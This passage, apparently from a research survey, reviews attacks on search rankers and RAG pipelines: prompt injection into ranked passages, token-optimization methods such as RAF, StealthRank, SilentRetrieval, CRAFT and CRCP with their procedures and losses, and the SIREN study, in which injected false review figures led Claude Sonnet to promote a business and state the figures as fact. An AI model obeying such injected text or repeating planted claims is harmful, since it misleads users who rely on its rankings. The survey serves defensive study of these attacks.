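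An ordinary spammer could not run this attack because, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge, it requires control of every irrelevant candidate and knowledge of which ones are irrelevant. The test measures how far a ranking can degrade, not how high a single attacker's document would rise among 99 untouched ones. Such a document would also have to get past the first-stage retriever.

### Why Flan-T5 resists

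The two Flan-T5 models resisted nearly all the injections, and their full rankings did not get worse under attack. They are also competent rankers. Flan-T5-XL scored 69.5% without an attack, slightly more than Gemma-3-4B. Gemma-3-1B also had low attack success rates, but it scored only 23.3%, so it probably resisted because it could hardly do the task.

Flan-T5 has an *encoder-decoder* architecture, in which one part of the network processes the whole input, with every word able to influence every other, and another part generates the answer. The other models use a single network that processes text from left to right. Yin and colleagues suggest that processing text in both directions makes the model less sensitive to an instruction near the end, and they recommend encoder-decoder models for more secure rankers.

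That recommendation rests on one model family, which also differs from the others in its training. There is also evidence against extending it to all encoder-decoder models. Parry and colleagues (2024), as cited in *GEO-Bench* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026), raised relevance scores by injecting prompt text into documents, and their targets included MonoT5, another encoder-decoder model. Flan-T5 may just be bad at following the particular instructions that Qian and colleagues wrote. It failed to produce valid lists even without an attack, which limits its use as a replacement.

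### RAF: choosing one token at a time

Xing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Reliable Rankers?*, introduced a white-box attack called Rank Anything First (RAF) in October 2025. It adds up to 30 tokens to a product description, and each token has to serve two goals. The first is to make the model begin its ranking with the target product. If $y_1, \dots, y_m$ are the tokens of the product's name and $c(x)$ is the ranking prompt with candidate token $x$ added, the ranking loss is

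$$\mathcal{L}_{rank}(x) = -\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log p\big(y_t \mid c(x),\, y_{<t}\big)$$

The readability loss is the negative log-probability of $x$ as the next token of the description. RAF then builds its text from left to right:

1. Put a random token in the next position.
2. Use the gradient of the ranking loss, together with each token's probability as a continuation, to shortlist 512 tokens.
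3. Calculate both losses exactly for every token on the shortlist, and combine them.
4. Draw one token at random, favouring those with a low combined loss.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the best candidate stops changing or the loss levels off, then move to the next position.

The shortlist is the first of the method's two stages and the exact comparison is the second. In the second stage, the weight on readability changes with the position:

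$$w_{read} = \beta\,\frac{H_{max} - H}{H_{max}}$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, a measure of its uncertainty, and $H_{max}$ is the largest possible value. Suppose the vocabulary has 128,000 tokens and $\beta$ is 2, as in the experiments. If the probability is spread evenly over ten tokens, the weight is 1.6. If it is spread evenly over a thousand, the weight is 0.8. RAF therefore gives more priority to natural wording where few continuations are likely, and more to rank where many are.

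Xing and colleagues tested RAF on lists of ten books, cameras or coffee machines in random order, using four open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Without an attack, the average rank should be 5.5. With RAF, the average across the 12 combinations of model and product type was about 3.7. On Llama-3.1-8B, optimizing only for rank gave an average of 5.0, compared with 3.7 when optimizing for both rank and readability. They think the readability goal helps the search converge by keeping the shortlist similar from one step to the next.

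The text RAF adds can be persuasive because it makes claims that, if true, might well make a shopper want the product ranked higher. For example, one addition to a book description states that the book won a major literary prize. RAF typically fails by writing a fluent continuation that doesn't improve the product's rank, or by adding nearly the same stock phrases to different products, which a check for repeated wording could catch.

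### StealthRank: sampling the whole text at once

Tang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *StealthRank*, adjust all positions together. Each position holds a score for every token in the vocabulary, so the text begins as a table of numbers, $\tilde y$. The attack tries to lower an "energy" with three parts:

$$E = 50\,E_{rank} + E_{fluency} + 5\,E_{words}$$

$E_{rank}$ is low when the model is likely to put the product first, $E_{fluency}$ is low when the scores agree with the model's own predictions for natural text, and $E_{words}$ is meant to penalize giveaway terms such as "top choice". (The paper prints this last term with a minus sign, which would reward those terms, so the sign is presumably a mistake.) The attack uses *Langevin dynamics*, which follows the gradient downhill but adds random noise at each step to avoid getting stuck:

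$$\tilde y \leftarrow \tilde y - \eta\,\nabla E(\tilde y) + \text{noise}$$

The noise shrinks over 2,000 steps. The attack then takes the highest-scoring token at each position. That conversion can undo some of the progress, because the search optimized mixtures of tokens rather than actual text.

Tang and colleagues reported average ranks between 1.5 and 2.5 in lists of ten. In a test on coffee machines, 6% of the texts that reached first place with the full method contained a forbidden term, compared with 62% with the ranking goal alone.

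The results are unstable. In one example, changing a single token removed the first-ranked product from the list. In a run reported by Xing and colleagues, a book ranked seventh with the initial text, first after 299 steps and ninth after 999. Tang and colleagues selected the text with the best ranking outcome after each round. Choosing the best of many unstable results can make an attack look stronger than it would be in a fresh test.

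### Later tests of both methods

When Xing and colleagues reran StealthRank, its average rank across their 12 combinations was about 5.7, slightly worse than with no attack. Nimase and colleagues then tested both methods on five datasets, with a ranking prompt that was not used to optimize the attacks. Xiyang Hu is the last author of their paper and of both attack papers. Nimase and colleagues measured *normalized rank gain*, the number of places gained divided by the largest possible gain, so 1 means a move from last to first.

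On Llama-3.1-8B, the model the attacks were optimized against, RAF gained 0.026 and StealthRank 0.031, each about a quarter of a place in a list of ten. RAF gained 0.18 on one set of products but lowered the target's rank on two other datasets. A gradient-free search that repeatedly queried the deployed ranker gained 0.179 overall. *Can It Reach the Generator?* (2026) found a similar gap after reranking. Gradient-based attacks reached only rank 7 or 8 of ten, while several others averaged about rank 3.25.

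The change in prompt probably explains part of the drop. When Nimase and colleagues rescored unchanged texts that StealthRank's own script had scored at 0.25, the score fell to 0.05 under the common test. That test differed in several ways, including the chat format, the wording of the query and the use of ten product orderings, and they did not measure the effect of each difference separately. RAF and StealthRank might still work well for an attacker who knows the exact ranking prompt, but the reported ranks don't show how well they work when the attacker has to guess it.

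StealthRank gained 0.115 on a cross-encoder, more than on any of the four LLM rankers. Nimase and colleagues suggest that its texts look closer to the query because they repeat product words. If so, much of the remaining effect comes from something like query stuffing rather than instruction following. One StealthRank text in their paper is mostly garbled but ends with a direct instruction to the ranker, so both mechanisms can occur in the same text.

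### SIREN: rankings drawn from web pages

A chatbot asked for the best hotels in a city may search the web, read several pages and write a ranked list. It ranks businesses instead of documents, but it takes the pages into its context much as a reranker takes in passages. In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (July 2026) studied an attacker who can edit one of those pages and wants a particular business listed first.

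The experiments replayed the pages found for four travel and restaurant queries, keeping their order and editing only one page. The targets were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. In each round, an attacking model proposed edits, the target wrote its list, and a judging model reported where the promoted business appeared. The loop stopped when the business reached first place or after 20 rounds. Each trial used one of 23 techniques, which differed in where the text went, whether it was encoded, and whether it made a claim about the business or gave the model an instruction.

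The business reached first place in 62 of 124 trials, but in none of the 160 runs with the original pages. Caville and colleagues replayed each successful edit ten times in fresh sessions, and the business came first in 80.5% of the replays (93.6% for Haiku and 58.3% for Sonnet). Repeated attempts were important, especially against Sonnet. In the tests of all 23 techniques, none of the 46 Sonnet trials succeeded in the first round, but 12 had succeeded by the twentieth. Haiku's total was 28 of 46.

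Claims worked much better than instructions. The table shows the average normalized rank gain, calculated from the best rank reached in each trial. Each average covers only two to six trials.

| Where the text goes | Haiku, claims | Haiku, instructions | Sonnet, claims | Sonnet, instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible page text | 1.00 | 0.38 | 0.92 | 0.04 |
| Link and image descriptions | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.63 | 0.00 |
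| The same descriptions, encoded in Base64 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Sonnet sometimes identified an instruction as an attempt to influence it and named the page it came from. It had much more trouble with false claims. In one trial, the attacker promoted a tour operator that was missing from Sonnet's original list. General praise hidden in link descriptions earned the operator only an honourable mention. Invented review figures, similar to the real ones Sonnet had cited for rival operators, brought it to second place, and the answer attributed the figures to the business. When the attacker repeated the same claim across many links, the operator dropped off the list. After the attacker removed the repetition, the operator came first and the answer stated the invented figures as fact.

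This attack can succeed even if the model ignores every instruction in a page, because the false figures would be good grounds for a recommendation if they were true. Separating documents from instructions would not stop it. The model would need some way to check the figures, such as comparing them with other pages.

### Do larger or newer models resist better?

On short passages with a fixed injection, larger models were mostly easier to attack. Success rates rose steeply with size in the Gemma-3 family, and the success rate of the criterion-changing attack on lists rose from 2.3% to 97.2% across the Qwen3 family. But Qwen3-0.6B was more vulnerable on pairs than several larger models, and the task-changing attack on pairs worked almost every time at every Qwen3 size. A model that follows instructions well is useful as a ranker and also more likely to follow an attacker's instructions, which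 may explain much of the trend.

In a test on ordinary web pages, by contrast, the smaller model was more vulnerable. Qian and colleagues took ten Google results for each of ten queries and added an instruction to change the ranking criterion to the end of the page that the model ranked last. Depending on the ranking prompt, the page rose by an average of 2.1 to 4.7 places with Llama-3-8B and 0.8 to 2.3 places with Llama-3-70B. The experiment is too small to overturn the results on short passages, but it undermines a general claim that larger models are more vulnerable.

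Some evidence suggests that newer models resist instructions better. Sonnet 5 almost completely resisted instructions in visible page text, even though the attacker could revise them for 20 rounds, while GPT-4.1-mini followed fixed ones in at least 97.5% of the cases in the table above. However, SIREN used longer pages and passed them to Sonnet 5 as labelled search results, not as part of the user's message. The labels, the page length and the newer model could each explain the difference.

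RAF's failure on GPT-5.1 is weaker evidence. Texts built using Llama-3.1-8B had an average rank of 5.76 on GPT-5.1, no better than the 5.5 expected without an attack, although Xing and colleagues describe this as partial effectiveness. They had no access to GPT-5.1's gradients, so the result doesn't show how the model would respond to text optimized for it.

None of these studies tested GPT-6.1 Sol or another model of its generation as a reranker. The fixed injections could be run on it at little cost, once with the passages in the user's message and once with them marked as search results. Comparing the two runs would help show whether any resistance comes from the model itself or from how the system presents the documents.

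## Transfer across models, query sets and corpora

Researchers use "transfer" for three different tests, which check whether an adversarial passage built for one model, query set or corpus also works on another. Passages often transfer easily to new queries and corpora as long as the model stays the same. Results conflict when the model changes, with some papers reporting success rates below 1% and others above 60%.

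### Near-zero transfer between retrievers

When Zhong and colleagues moved their HotFlip passages between similar retrievers in 2023, the success rate stayed under 0.5%. In the 2025 reproduction of their attack, the rate was 0.0% for most pairs. In their 2026 comparison of eight retrievers, Li and colleagues built 50 passages using each retriever and inserted them unchanged into the collections searched by the other seven. They ran this test on Natural Questions, MS MARCO and HotpotQA with five random seeds, and no pair of different retrievers reached a top-20 success rate of 1%.

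Eight retrievers make 56 source-target pairs, so the three datasets give 168 results. Of these, 49 are not informative about transfer, because the passages hardly worked on the retriever they were built for. On MS MARCO, the passages built for Qwen3-Embedding, Linq, GTE and ReasonIR all had success rates below 1% on their own model. The same was true of GTE's passages on the other two datasets and ReasonIR's on HotpotQA.

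Contriever-MS is a much better test of transfer, because passages made to attack it succeeded for 89% to 99% of queries on that model and still failed on the other seven retrievers. Vector length probably explains only part of this. The other seven use cosine similarity, so a long vector can help a passage on Contriever-MS but not on them. However, BGE-M3 also uses cosine similarity, and passages made to attack it fell from 55.0% success on BGE-M3 to under 1% on the six other cosine models. Passages made for the other retrievers also almost never succeeded on Contriever-MS, although it is by far the easiest of the eight to attack directly.

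A stronger search method doesn't remove the problem. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that GASLITE's passages transferred mainly between models of the same family.

These tests cover only direct transfer. An attacker who trains a surrogate to imitate the target has a better chance of success, and Li and colleagues describe such attacks as an open threat. They did not test these attacks because a poor imitation would make the target look safer than it is, and training a good imitation of each large retriever would take substantial resources.

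### Prefixes tuned on OpenAI's embeddings

Chang and colleagues tested whether their ten-token prefixes work on models other than the one used to find them, again with one passage per known FiQA query and a cutoff of five results. Prefixes tuned on OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small succeeded for 74% of queries on average across eight models, and for more than 60% on every model except Contriever.

The eight models seem to include OpenAI's own, where the attack isn't a transfer. This makes little difference to the average, because the prefixes reached 80% on that model in another test, and without that figure the other seven average about 73%.

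Transfer also worked well among the Qwen embedding models, including Alibaba's closed one. But prefixes tuned on the smallest Qwen3 model succeeded for only 10% of queries on OpenAI's model. Transfer in one direction therefore doesn't imply transfer in the other, and an attacker who has to guess the target gets very different results depending on which model they tune prefixes on. Chang and colleagues conclude that a successful attack probably requires some knowledge of the target's embedding model, or a good guess.

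It isn't clear why attacks built on OpenAI's model transfer so well. Odd strings of tokens may raise its scores less, so the search has to settle on words related to the query, which also raise other models' scores. Scattering a prefix's tokens makes it ineffective on OpenAI's model, which fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation. Contriever's resistance is easier to explain, because Chang and colleagues score every model by cosine, which removes the weakness that makes Contriever so easy to attack elsewhere.

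### SilentRetrieval: editing a passage that already ranks first

Qian (2026), in *SilentRetrieval*, reports the highest transfer rates for a gradient attack. The attacker wants a RAG system to give a false answer to one known query, and builds one passage for it as follows:

1. Take the genuine passage that ranks first for the query and bring it to about 100 tokens.
2. Calculate the gradient at every position, pick the three positions where it is largest, and shortlist ten replacement tokens for each.
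3. Search for the best combination of three simultaneous replacements, keeping five candidates at a time, and accept the winner only if the text stays fluent enough.
4. Repeat for up to 500 rounds, stopping early if the score levels off.
5. Have a language model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, write up to five sentences that continue the passage and state the false answer. Append the one that fits the passage best.

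The search maximizes

$$\text{sim}\big(E(q),E(d)\big) - 0.1\cdot\max\big(0,\ \text{PPL}(d) - 50\big)$$

where PPL is the perplexity under GPT-2, an older language model. Genuine Natural Questions passages average 28.4, and about 95% of them are below 50. A draft with a perplexity of 45 pays no penalty, while one at 53 loses 0.3. Changing three tokens together helps because replacing a noun, for example, often requires a different verb or adjective around it. With one replacement at a time, success on Contriever was 79.8% instead of 84.6%.

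Qian built the passages on Contriever, with a collection of 361,000 Natural Questions passages, and then tested the same texts on five other retrievers.

| Retriever | Top-10 success rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Contriever, attacked directly | 84.6 |
| DPR | 72.8 |
| BGE-base | 67.3 |
| OpenAI text-embedding-ada-002 | 64.7 |
| ColBERTv2 | 61.4 |
| Cohere embed-v3 | 57.2 |

The five transfer results average 64.7%. The figure for ColBERTv2, a later version of ColBERT, is surprisingly high given that Zhong and colleagues reached only 11.5% of queries when they attacked the original ColBERT directly with 50 passages. But their passages had to work for many unseen queries, and the attack didn't start from a passage that already answered the question.

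That starting point makes the 64.7% hard to interpret. An unedited copy of the first-ranked passage would reach the top ten without any optimization, and other good retrievers would probably rank it high too. The token search only has to keep the passage near the top after the false answer is added. The fair control is therefore the original passage with only a false sentence appended. On Contriever, this control reached the top ten for 38.2% of queries, so the search appears to have added about 46 percentage points. Qian doesn't report this control for any of the five retrievers in the transfer test.

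A large part of SilentRetrieval's transfer may come from the genuine passages it builds on. In Tamber and Lin's test, 59.6% of top-ranked MS MARCO passages stayed in BGE-base's top five with a random sentence added at the end. SilentRetrieval's passages reached BGE-base's top ten for 67.3% of queries. The datasets and cutoffs differ, so the gap between the two figures doesn't measure how much the attack itself contributes.

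Qian also tried other starting passages, though only on Contriever. Starting from a random passage on the same topic lowered success by 6.3 points, and starting from one drawn from the whole collection lowered it by 22.1. Repeating the transfer test with the random passages would show how much of the optimization's effect carries over, because those passages wouldn't rank high on any retriever before optimization.

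### CRAFT on rankers it was not trained on

CRAFT has the broadest transfer test among attacks on rerankers. Bigdeli and colleagues trained it with feedback from MiniLM, a cross-encoder, and tested its edited documents on four other models. Two of these, DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA, are also cross-encoders. The others are Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, a dense retriever used here to rerank the candidates, and RankZephyr, a 7-billion-parameter listwise LLM reranker that orders 20 documents at a time.

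The conclusion depends on the measure of success, most clearly for the documents that MiniLM had ranked last. On MS MARCO, CRAFT raised 99.6% of these documents in RankZephyr's ranking, but only 25.5% reached the top 50 and 5.6% the top ten. On the TREC 2019 queries, 51.6% reached the top 50 and 23.5% the top ten. The many hard queries in the MS MARCO test set probably explain much of the difference.

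Bigdeli and colleagues ran the same test on earlier attacks. The table shows the percentage of bottom-ranked MS MARCO documents that reached the top 50.

| Attack | MiniLM | DistilRoBERTa | ELECTRA | Qwen3-Embedding | RankZephyr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| PAT | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Brittle-BERT | 23.4 | 22.1 | 25.9 | 5.5 | 2.3 |
| IDEM | 34.5 | 33.9 | 32.2 | 12.7 | 12.1 |
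| EMPRA | 40.8 | 40.1 | 39.3 | 13.8 | 11.1 |
| AttChain | 42.4 | 40.5 | 40.3 | 27.4 | 20.4 |
| CRAFT (Llama 70B) | 70.5 | 59.9 | 57.8 | 31.4 | 25.5 |

Every attack that worked on MiniLM worked nearly as well on the two other cross-encoders, but all of them lost much more of their success on the dense retriever and the LLM reranker. CRAFT remained the most successful attack on every model. It also lost some success on the other cross-encoders, probably because its training had adapted it to MiniLM.

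### A rise in score is easier to transfer than a high rank

A simple model helps to connect these results. Suppose that a model $m$ scores passage $p$ for query $q$ as

$$s_m(q,p) = a(q,p) + b_m(q,p)$$

where $a$ is the part on which all models agree and $b_m$ is peculiar to one model. An attacker who searches on model 1 raises $a + b_1$. On model 2, the gain in $a$ carries over, but the gain in $b_1$ is lost.

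Suppose a message scores 0.2 on both models. The search raises its score to 0.9 on model 1, with 0.4 of the gain coming from $a$ and 0.3 from $b_1$. On model 2 the resulting passage scores 0.2 + 0.4 = 0.6, three times the score of the message alone, so a document with this text would almost certainly rise in the ranking. But if the tenth-best genuine passage scores 0.7, the adversarial passage is still outside the top ten. In CRAFT's results on RankZephyr, nearly every document likewise rises but few reach the top.

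Explaining why the papers conflict then requires knowing what makes the shared part large. They differ in how many queries each passage targets, whether the text is fluent, and how closely the source and target models are related. No study has varied these factors one at a time, but comparing results across papers rules out some simple explanations.

### One known query or thousands

Transfer across models differs most clearly between passages that target many queries and those that target one. MS MARCO has about half a million training queries, so if 50 passages divide them, each must target about 10,000. A 50-token passage can't contain the important words of that many queries. Its ranking therefore depends on its position in one model's vector space, and another model can place the same text somewhere else entirely. A passage for one known query can contain that query's words, or text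 on exactly its subject, and any competent model will score it somewhat higher for this.

All the high transfer rates come from attacks on single known queries, but targeting one query doesn't guarantee transfer. The prefixes tuned on the smallest Qwen3 model also targeted one query each, and they reached only 10% on OpenAI's model. None of the transfer tests described here directly measures how the number of targeted queries affects transfer. Such a test would build passages for one query, ten queries and a thousand queries on the same source model, then try each group on the same targets.

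### Fluent text or token strings

SilentRetrieval and CRAFT both produce readable text, which suggests that fluency helps transfer. This is plausible because all of these models were trained on ordinary prose and should score it more similarly than they score gibberish.

Adversarial text doesn't have to be fluent to transfer, though. Chang and colleagues optimized their prefixes only for similarity, not readability, and the ones tuned on OpenAI's model transferred well. Documents with Brittle-BERT's added tokens scored 0.2 on an automatic measure of linguistic acceptability, compared with 0.8 for the originals, but the attack worked as well on DistilRoBERTa and ELECTRA as on MiniLM.

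Fluency may matter more when the target is a different kind of model. In the table above, Brittle-BERT's rate fell by about 90% from MiniLM to RankZephyr, while IDEM's fell by 65% and CRAFT's by 64%. But IDEM and CRAFT also write sentences that link the document to the query, which Brittle-BERT doesn't, so this comparison doesn't isolate fluency.

### Related models

Models from the same family often share a base model, a tokenizer and much of their training data. Attacks transfer well among the Qwen embedding models, and GASLITE's attacks transfer within families, which suggests that this overlap helps transfer.

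Li and colleagues found that a shared base model does not guarantee transfer. ReasonEmbed and the largest Qwen3-Embedding model both derive from Qwen3, yet HotFlip passages built on ReasonEmbed reached less than 1% of HotpotQA queries on Qwen3-Embedding, compared with 11.0% for a direct attack on that model. Further training can evidently make two related models vulnerable to different passages. The attack also differed from the one within the Qwen family, since HotFlip's passages targeted many queries and the prefixes targeted one.

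Transfer doesn't require a shared tokenizer, since CRAFT's attacks transferred between MiniLM and DistilRoBERTa, which tokenize text differently. All three cross-encoders in the test were trained to rank passages for MS MARCO, so they may have learned to treat similar features as signs of relevance.

### How much is just word overlap?

Query stuffing uses no model, so it can't transfer from one model to another. Yet in Ben-Tov and Sharif's test on known queries, stuffed passages reached the top ten fairly often on all nine retrievers. If these passages had been described as optimized against a tenth model, the attack would have seemed to transfer well. Any transfer rate for a known query therefore needs to be compared with the rate for text that contains the query's words but wasn't optimized.

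Few of the positive transfer results include a simple control, such as a copied query or unoptimized text. Chang and colleagues compare their main attack with both a copied query and the message alone, but they describe neither control for the transfer test. SilentRetrieval includes its unoptimized control only on Contriever. The CRAFT study compares seven attacks with each other but not with a copied query or a plain sentence on the topic. This omission matters because CRAFT's rule on key terms builds in some term overlap, and a copied query had beaten EMPRA when EMPRA lacked a good imitation of the target model.

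The near-zero results don't need this control, since there is no success to explain, but they fit the word-overlap account. HotFlip's passages contain some topical words, though too few that match any particular query for the passages to rank in the top 20 on a model they weren't built for.

Word overlap can't fully explain transfer, however. The prefixes in Chang and colleagues' transfer test all had the same length and the same kind of target, but their success on other models depended heavily on which model they were tuned on. Counting the words each prefix shares with the query would show whether those tuned on OpenAI's model simply contain more of them. Scoring the finished passages with BM25 would be another easy check, because BM25 scores depend only on word overlap.

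### From one query to another

When the model stays fixed, geometry works in the attacker's favour. Take vectors of length 1, and suppose that a passage has cosine $s$ with one query and that a second query has cosine $c$ with the first. The passage's cosine with the second query is then at least

$$\cos\big(\arccos s + \arccos c\big)$$

as long as the two angles add up to no more than 180 degrees. For $s = 0.9$ and $c = 0.95$, the minimum is 0.72. That is the worst case, in which the second query lies on the far side of the first as seen from the passage. If it lies off to the side instead, at a right angle, the cosine is $s \cdot c$, or about 0.86. A passage close to one query is therefore never far from its paraphrases. No such guarantee holds between models, because a second model is free to place the passage and the query far apart.

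In experiments, GASLITE's concept passages and Chang and colleagues' prefixes both kept most of their success when the wording of the queries changed.

Qian tested rewording more strictly, by asking each question in three further ways and counting an attack as successful only if the RAG system kept giving the false answer. Of the attacks that had worked on the original question, 32.3% failed this test. In a manual check of 200 such failures, changed retrieval results caused 43.5%, and most of the rest came from how the language model handled the retrieved text. Changed retrieval results therefore eliminated about 14% of the original successes across the three rewordings.

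Success falls faster when one passage has to cover several queries. On Contriever, a SilentRetrieval passage for a single query reached the top ten 84.6% of the time, compared with 76.3% for a passage covering two related queries and 58.4% for one covering five. Using three passages for a single query raised the rate to 94.3%.

### From one collection to another

A dense retriever computes a passage's vector without looking at the rest of the collection, so an attacker's passage has the same similarity to a given query wherever it is inserted. The similarity it needs to reach the top ten depends on the other passages, and adding genuine passages can only raise this threshold or leave it unchanged. A passage that reaches the top ten in a large collection would therefore also reach it in any part of that collection. The reverse doesn't hold, so success in a small test collection can overstate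 what the attacker would achieve in a full one.

SilentRetrieval tests how collection size affects an attack on one known query. Qian started with the 361,000 passages of the main test and added samples from Wikipedia. Top-10 success on Contriever fell from 84.6% to 81.4% with a million passages, 77.8% with 10 million and 74.2% with 21 million. (The last two figures come from a sample of 1,500 queries.) Success therefore fell by only about ten points in a collection 58 times as large. Most of the added passages have nothing to do with the query, so they can't outrank an adversarial passage this similar to it. An attack on many queries at once is more vulnerable to a larger collection, because its passages are only moderately similar to each query and the collection contains many more genuine passages that are equally similar.

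Tests on a new dataset usually change the queries and the collection together. In 2023, Zhong and colleagues built passages from Natural Questions queries and inserted them into FiQA. The passages fooled Contriever on 94.1% of FiQA's queries, even though general-knowledge questions and questions about personal finance have little in common. Contriever's bias toward long vectors helps the attacker here too, as does the size of FiQA, which has only about 58,000 documents compared with 2.7 million in Natural Questions. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well the attack would transfer against retrievers that limit vector length.

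Ben-Tov and Sharif repeated the experiment with GASLITE on a wider range of retrievers. They inserted passages from their attacks on arbitrary MS MARCO and Natural Questions queries into other collections. The passages worked there too, especially in single-subject collections such as FiQA and SciFact, which covers scientific claims. Ben-Tov and Sharif suggest that a varied sample of queries produces passages that also suit narrower subjects.

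Collection size, rather than the narrow subject, could explain the higher success on SciFact, which has only 5,183 documents. A hundred adversarial passages, the largest number in GASLITE's attack on arbitrary queries, would make up almost 2% of SciFact, compared with about 0.001% of MS MARCO. A researcher could separate the two explanations by cutting MS MARCO down to 5,000 passages and running the same attack on MS MARCO queries. If success rose to the level seen on SciFact, the narrow subject would explain little of the difference.

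The most realistic test on a new collection used OpenWebUI, a RAG application, with its default settings. Ben-Tov and Sharif loaded the seven Harry Potter novels into it and hid ten GASLITE passages at random places in the first book. They had built these passages from Bing users' questions about Harry Potter, for the open retriever MiniLM, which is also the application's default. GPT-4 then wrote 20 new questions about how the books present Harry. For 13 of them (65%), the three passages that the application retrieved included at least one adversarial passage. The same message without triggers appeared for one question.

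Unlike most of the model-transfer tests, this test has an unoptimized control, and the gap between 13 and 1 is large even for a sample of 20. However, the competing passages were probably weak matches for the queries. Novels seldom answer a reader's question directly, so the threshold for entering the top three results may have been low. By comparison, on MiniLM, ten passages per concept reached the top ten MS MARCO results for only 37.9% of queries on average.

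OpenWebUI also split the books into chunks, and many adversarial passages shared a chunk with ordinary text from the novel. This didn't stop the attack on MiniLM, but the result may differ on other models. When Chang and colleagues moved a prefix optimized for the start of a text further in, most models still returned the passage for more than half of the queries. On OpenAI's model, success fell from 80% to nearly zero at position 20. Optimizing the prefix for the end of the text brought success back to 60%, but an attacker who doesn't control how the system splits documents can't be sure where in a chunk the prefix will be.

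*Semantic Chameleon* reports that a poisoning attack did not transfer to a vendor's technical corpus, but it tested only three scenarios there. An attack that works half the time would fail all three tests one time in eight, so a test this small can't show that technical collections are safe.

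## Attacks against whole search pipelines

Most of the results so far come from attacks on a single model. In a RAG system, an adversarial passage may have to get through five stages before it affects an answer:

1. *Chunking* cuts documents into shorter pieces before indexing. A cut can split a trigger or separate it from its message, and a short passage can end up in the same chunk as its neighbours' text.
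2. The first-stage retriever may leave the passage out.
3. The reranker may move it up or down.
4. *Truncation* keeps only the first few chunks for the language model.
5. The language model writes an answer, which may repeat the passage's claim, ignore it or contradict it.

Let $R$ be the event that the retriever returns the passage, $T$ that the passage is still there after truncation, and $A$ that the answer comes out as the attacker wants. If the passage can affect the answer only by reaching the language model, then

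$$P(A) = P(R)\cdot P(T \mid R)\cdot P(A \mid T)$$

With values of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, an attack that succeeds 90% of the time against the retriever changes only 36% of answers. RAG papers often call $P(A)$ the "attack success rate", but that phrase has other meanings, so *answer success rate* is clearer.

### Chunking and reranking together

*When Poison Fails After Retrieval* (Nie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests three earlier attacks on a RAG system with and without chunking and reranking. PoisonedRAG copies the target query into the document, RAG Paradox is a black-box attack, and Joint-GCG uses gradients from both the retriever and the language model. The table gives answer success rates, in percent, on Natural Questions with GPT-4o writing the answers. CRCP is the attack the paper proposes.

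| Attack | Retriever only | With chunking and reranking |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 88.2 | 13.3 |
| RAG Paradox | 90.2 | 15.1 |
| Joint-GCG | 94.3 | 32.2 |
| CRCP | 92.8 | 92.2 |

Across three datasets and six language models, the earlier attacks fell from 84–96% to 12–37%, while CRCP stayed at 89–96% in the full pipeline.

To explain the losses, Nie and colleagues measured how much of a document's similarity to the query survives in its best chunk:

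$$\text{retention} = \frac{\max_{c}\ \text{sim}(q,c)}{\text{sim}(q,D)}$$

Retention is the similarity of a document's best chunk divided by the similarity of the whole document. If the document has a similarity of 0.9 and its best chunk has 0.3, the retention is 0.33. With chunks of 128 characters, median retention was between 0.30 and 0.34 for the earlier attacks and 0.81 for CRCP. Nie and colleagues estimate that a chunk needs a retention of about 0.70 to survive reranking.

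Even the largest chunks in this study, at 512 characters, are shorter than the 100-word passages that Karpukhin and colleagues used, and the earlier attacks' median retention at that size was already close to 0.70. The low figure for PoisonedRAG is also surprising, because a 128-character chunk has room for most copied questions, and a chunk containing the question should be at least as similar to the query as the whole document is.

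CRCP stands for Chunk-aware and Rerank-Consistent Poisoning. It prepares a passage for several stages at once:

1. GPT-4o drafts a passage that discusses the query and leads to the attacker's answer.
2. The attack splits the draft at several chunk sizes.
3. It scores every chunk with a retriever and a cross-encoder, then shifts the chunk's boundaries at random and measures how much the retrieval score changes.
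4. It uses the gradient of the combined score to swap tokens, then returns to step 2.

With the default weights, the combined score is

$$s_{ret} + 2\,s_{rerank} + 0.5\,C - 0.3\,B$$

where $B$ is the change from shifting the boundaries and $C$ is the average similarity between the query and the vectors of the chunk's tokens. The paper calls $C$ coherence, but as defined it measures closeness to the query, not whether the text hangs together. The attacker needs open models of the same type as the target's, though not the target's own weights or chunk size.

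It isn't clear which parts of the score matter most. In the paper's table, GPT-4o's 92.2% success rate falls to 55.8% without the reranker term, 61.3% without $B$ and 43.4% without $C$. But the text calls the reranker term the most important and gives the loss from removing $C$ as 19 points instead of 49. In another table, success is only 45.3% when the reranker term has a low weight, which is worse than removing the term. With the retrieval term alone, success falls to 14.2%, about the level of PoisonedRAG. None of these tests uses GPT-4o's draft without token swaps, so they don't show how much the optimization adds to a fluent passage that already answers the question.

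### Seven attacks on a shopping assistant

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (May 2026) follows seven attacks through a product search built on Amazon listings. A retriever picks ten products, the language model Qwen3-8B reranks them, and the same model recommends three of the top five.

One attack adds a fixed instruction taken from *The Ranking Blind Spot*. In three others, a language model writes the added text and revises it based on the results. Two of these, CORE-Review and CORE-Reason, present the text as a review or as reasoning. The third is TAP, a jailbreaking method that *Ranking Manipulation for Conversational Search Engines* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2024) adapted to promote products. TAP tries several revisions at each step and develops only the best. The last three attacks, RAF, StealthRank and the older STS, use gradients to choose tokens.

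Earlier studies had usually given the edited listing directly to the language model that writes the recommendations. The first experiment added a reranker but still assumed that the retriever returned the edited listing, in tenth place. Reranking raised the share of attacked products that the model recommended by an average of 16.5 percentage points. Cutting the list to five reduced this gain by 4.6 points. The gain from reranking averaged 25.5 points for the fixed instruction and the three attacks written by a language model (average rank about 3.25 after reranking), and 4.5 points for the gradient attacks (rank 7 or 8).

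The gradient attacks' small gain may be mostly ordinary reordering. A product in last place cannot fall, so any reranker that orders products differently from the retriever will tend to raise it. A later test used products that the reranker, not the retriever, had ranked tenth before the attack. The gradient attacks moved them to an average rank of about 9.3, while the other four attacks moved them to between 3.8 and 4.6.

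With truncation, TAP lost 17 points because it often moved a product only as far as ranks 6 to 10. The fixed instruction lost half a point because it usually put the product well inside the top five.

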